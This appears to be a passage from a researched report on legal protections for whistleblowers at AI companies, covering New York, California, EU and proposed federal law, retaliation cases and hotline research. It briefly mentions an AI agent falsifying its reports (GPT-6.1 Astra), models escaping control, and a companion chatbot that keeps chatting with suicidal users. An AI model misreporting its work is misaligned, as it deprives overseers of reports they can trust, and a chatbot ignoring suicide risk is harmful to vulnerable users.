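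New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed. Accounts differ on whether the March amendment restored any of them.

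The omission may matter less than it seems because New York's general whistleblower law already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, and a threat to one person can be enough. For a worried tester, this law is therefore broader than California's AI law. In most cases, the person reporting must try to tell the employer before going to a public body.

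### Europe and the proposal in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects job applicants, contractors and former employees as well as current staff. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, it must prove that it had another reason.

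Starting on 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends legal protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. For about eight months, employees who reported a breach of the Act through the tool did not have this protection unless another law covered them. It is also doubtful how much European law helps an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law.

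Europe is the exception, because the EU directive may protect someone who goes to the press. According to the appendix for EU countries in OpenAI's policy, this protection can apply if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time. It can also apply if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

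Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if they don't identify a law that was broken. Federal employees have had a similar right for decades. A whistleblower who wins a case could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

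The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes late in the year. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the original bill in mid-October.

AIWI thinks the bill would leave gaps even if Congress passed it. The bill would not protect someone who goes public after other channels fail. AIWI also wants a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, like the one the SEC already enforces for financial misconduct. It also wants court orders that could stop retaliation early. These orders matter in a dispute over a release because an employee who gets her job back two years later returns after the launch.

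### A product manager in California

Suppose the product manager for companion mode works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. Her data show that some lonely users are seeing friends less and sleeping badly. She emails her director to ask for a delay, and two weeks later the company fires her.

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect her. Her job is to plan features, so she probably isn't in the group that may report catastrophic risks. The risk also doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic. Hundreds of users could be seriously harmed, but not in a single incident, and emotional dependence doesn't involve weapons, autonomous crime or a model that escapes control. The company hasn't broken SB 53 either, because the law's safety duties all concern catastrophic risks.

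California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every employee in every industry. It protects reports to a manager or the government, but only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking a law. An email saying only that companion mode is bad for lonely people probably fails that test.

She may have a better case than she realises, however. Since January 2026, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. If her email said that the bot kept chatting when users mentioned suicide, she would be reporting a possible violation. She could still be protected if she was wrong about the law, as long as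 her belief was reasonable.

| What she reports | To whom | Protection in California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely adults are becoming dependent on the bot | Her director or the attorney general | Probably none |
| The bot has no working protocol for suicidal users | Her director or the attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| The same missing protocol | A journalist | Probably none |
| The company misled the public about catastrophic risks | Her director or the attorney general | Yes, with reasonable cause |

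General employment law also makes it easier for her to win a retaliation case. Because she lost her job within 90 days of making a protected report, the court starts by presuming that the company retaliated. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It can't defend itself by arguing that her director already knew about the missing protocol, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows about the problem. The law would also have protected her if she had refused to take part in something illegal.

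None of this delays companion mode. If she wins, she gets money and perhaps her job back, but the feature may have been on sale the whole time.

In New York she could argue that dependence is itself a substantial and specific danger to public health, though a court might not agree. The federal bill would let her make a similar argument. In Europe she could point to the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if she reasonably thought the bot did so in a way that caused significant harm.

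If she worked at OpenAI, the company's own policy would clearly cover her, since it forbids retaliation over any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers. This would be her broadest protection, but also the hardest to rely on in court. AIWI warns that internal policies don't usually create enforceable rights, because most US technology companies reserve the right to dismiss people at any time.

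### Trust, retaliation and results

The people who would use these channels often don't trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies, and says a large share did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected a report would be useless, or a trap. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. One former insider said managers automatically heard about anyone who took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who talk to a whistleblowers' group are probably warier than their colleagues, but employees who are afraid to ask about a hotline are unlikely to use it.

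Several people have gone to court since 2025. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, sued in November 2025, saying the company had fired him days after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said he had performed poorly. Devin Kim sued over Grok in a California state court in June 2026, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

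Other disputes involve organisations that use AI rather than build it. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) describes an AI specialist who says the clinic fired her for complaining about compliance. It reports that she had received a raise and thanks before the clinic put her on a performance plan. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a man whose data showed that the tool was hurting veterans' claims. The agency approved his blog post and later let him go.

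Retaliation lawsuits are about what happened to the employee, so they may never establish whether a product was dangerous. They also can't show how common retaliation is, since people whose reports went well have no reason to sue.

A similar problem affects a figure that AIWI takes from Stephen Kohn, a whistleblowers' lawyer, and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people report inside the company first, as about three-quarters of those who won SEC rewards had done, so internal reports would make up most of the cases even if going straight to a regulator were just as risky. For example, if 950 people report internally and 50 externally, and a tenth of each group suffers retaliation, 95% of the cases will involve internal reports.

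Older research on fraud gives a better idea of the risk to people whose names become public. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light. In 82% of cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

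Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. An engineer who reports a dangerous chatbot usually has no comparable reward to weigh against the salary and stock she could lose. Paying for AI safety reports would be harder, though, because a near miss produces no recovered money to share.

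The best evidence that internal reports help companies comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using data from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's hotline. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and to pay smaller amounts. In a 2018 article about the research, Stubben and Welch reported that companies one standard deviation higher in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

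A busy hotline may therefore be a good sign, because managers hear about problems while they can still fix them. Alternatively, well-run companies may both earn their employees' trust and get sued less, in which case adding a hotline to a badly run company would achieve little. Most reports in such systems concern matters like harassment, theft and accounting, which usually involve breaking rules the company already wants to enforce. An objection to companion mode is different because it challenges something the company plans to sell.

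Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, counted a report as effective if it helped to end the wrongdoing within a reasonable time. They argued that this is more likely when the person reporting is credible and powerful, the recipient is supportive, the evidence is convincing, the practice is clearly illegal, and the organisation does not depend on it. The tester of companion mode falls short on nearly all of these conditions. By contrast, an engineer who can show that an AI agent falsifies its reports has strong evidence, and the employer would lose customers over the fault. OpenAI's researchers were in roughly this position with GPT-6.1 Astra.

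People take concerns to the press partly because they can't meet these conditions inside the company. Shane Jones spent three months reporting concerns internally before CNBC ran its story, and more than two dozen people spoke to Mills about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. A journalist can put pressure on a company over a problem even if no law is at stake. But OpenAI's policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and US law would seldom protect an anonymous source who was identified.

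### False alarms and secrets

Reports can also harm colleagues who did nothing wrong, and each one takes up the time of the few experts who can assess it. An employee may misread a test result or not know about a safeguard that another team has added. Someone facing dismissal might file a report to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. OpenAI withdraws protection from anyone who knowingly makes a false report, and the EU directive requires penalties for it. Requiring employees to be right would be far worse, because a tester can seldom prove harm before launch. False alarms also do little harm currently, since a report to a hotline does not pause a release. If companies let reports pause releases, they would need to screen them quickly, or a rival team could hold up a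 launch by filing one.

Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy too. A leaked description of how to get past a model's filters could help criminals before engineers fix the flaw, and a leaked training method could help a competitor. The 2024 letter acknowledges that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

A confidential report to a regulator avoids much of this damage, and the law partly allows for it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover reports of dangers that are still legal. California's channels to the attorney general and the incident office have no special confidentiality rules, which is bad for both the person reporting and a company that wants to keep its secrets.

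The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is enforcing confidentiality rules or retaliating. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. In a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. They also said they feared that talk about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI then said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

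Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. The other two accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026). Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

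Koch and his co-writers campaign for whistleblowers and side with the three researchers. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers shared something they should have kept secret. But OpenAI's promise to let staff report outside the company covers public authorities, and METR isn't one. SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among those who may receive a protected report either. An employee who finds a fault while working with an outside evaluator may therefore have to ask her employer how much she can pass on.
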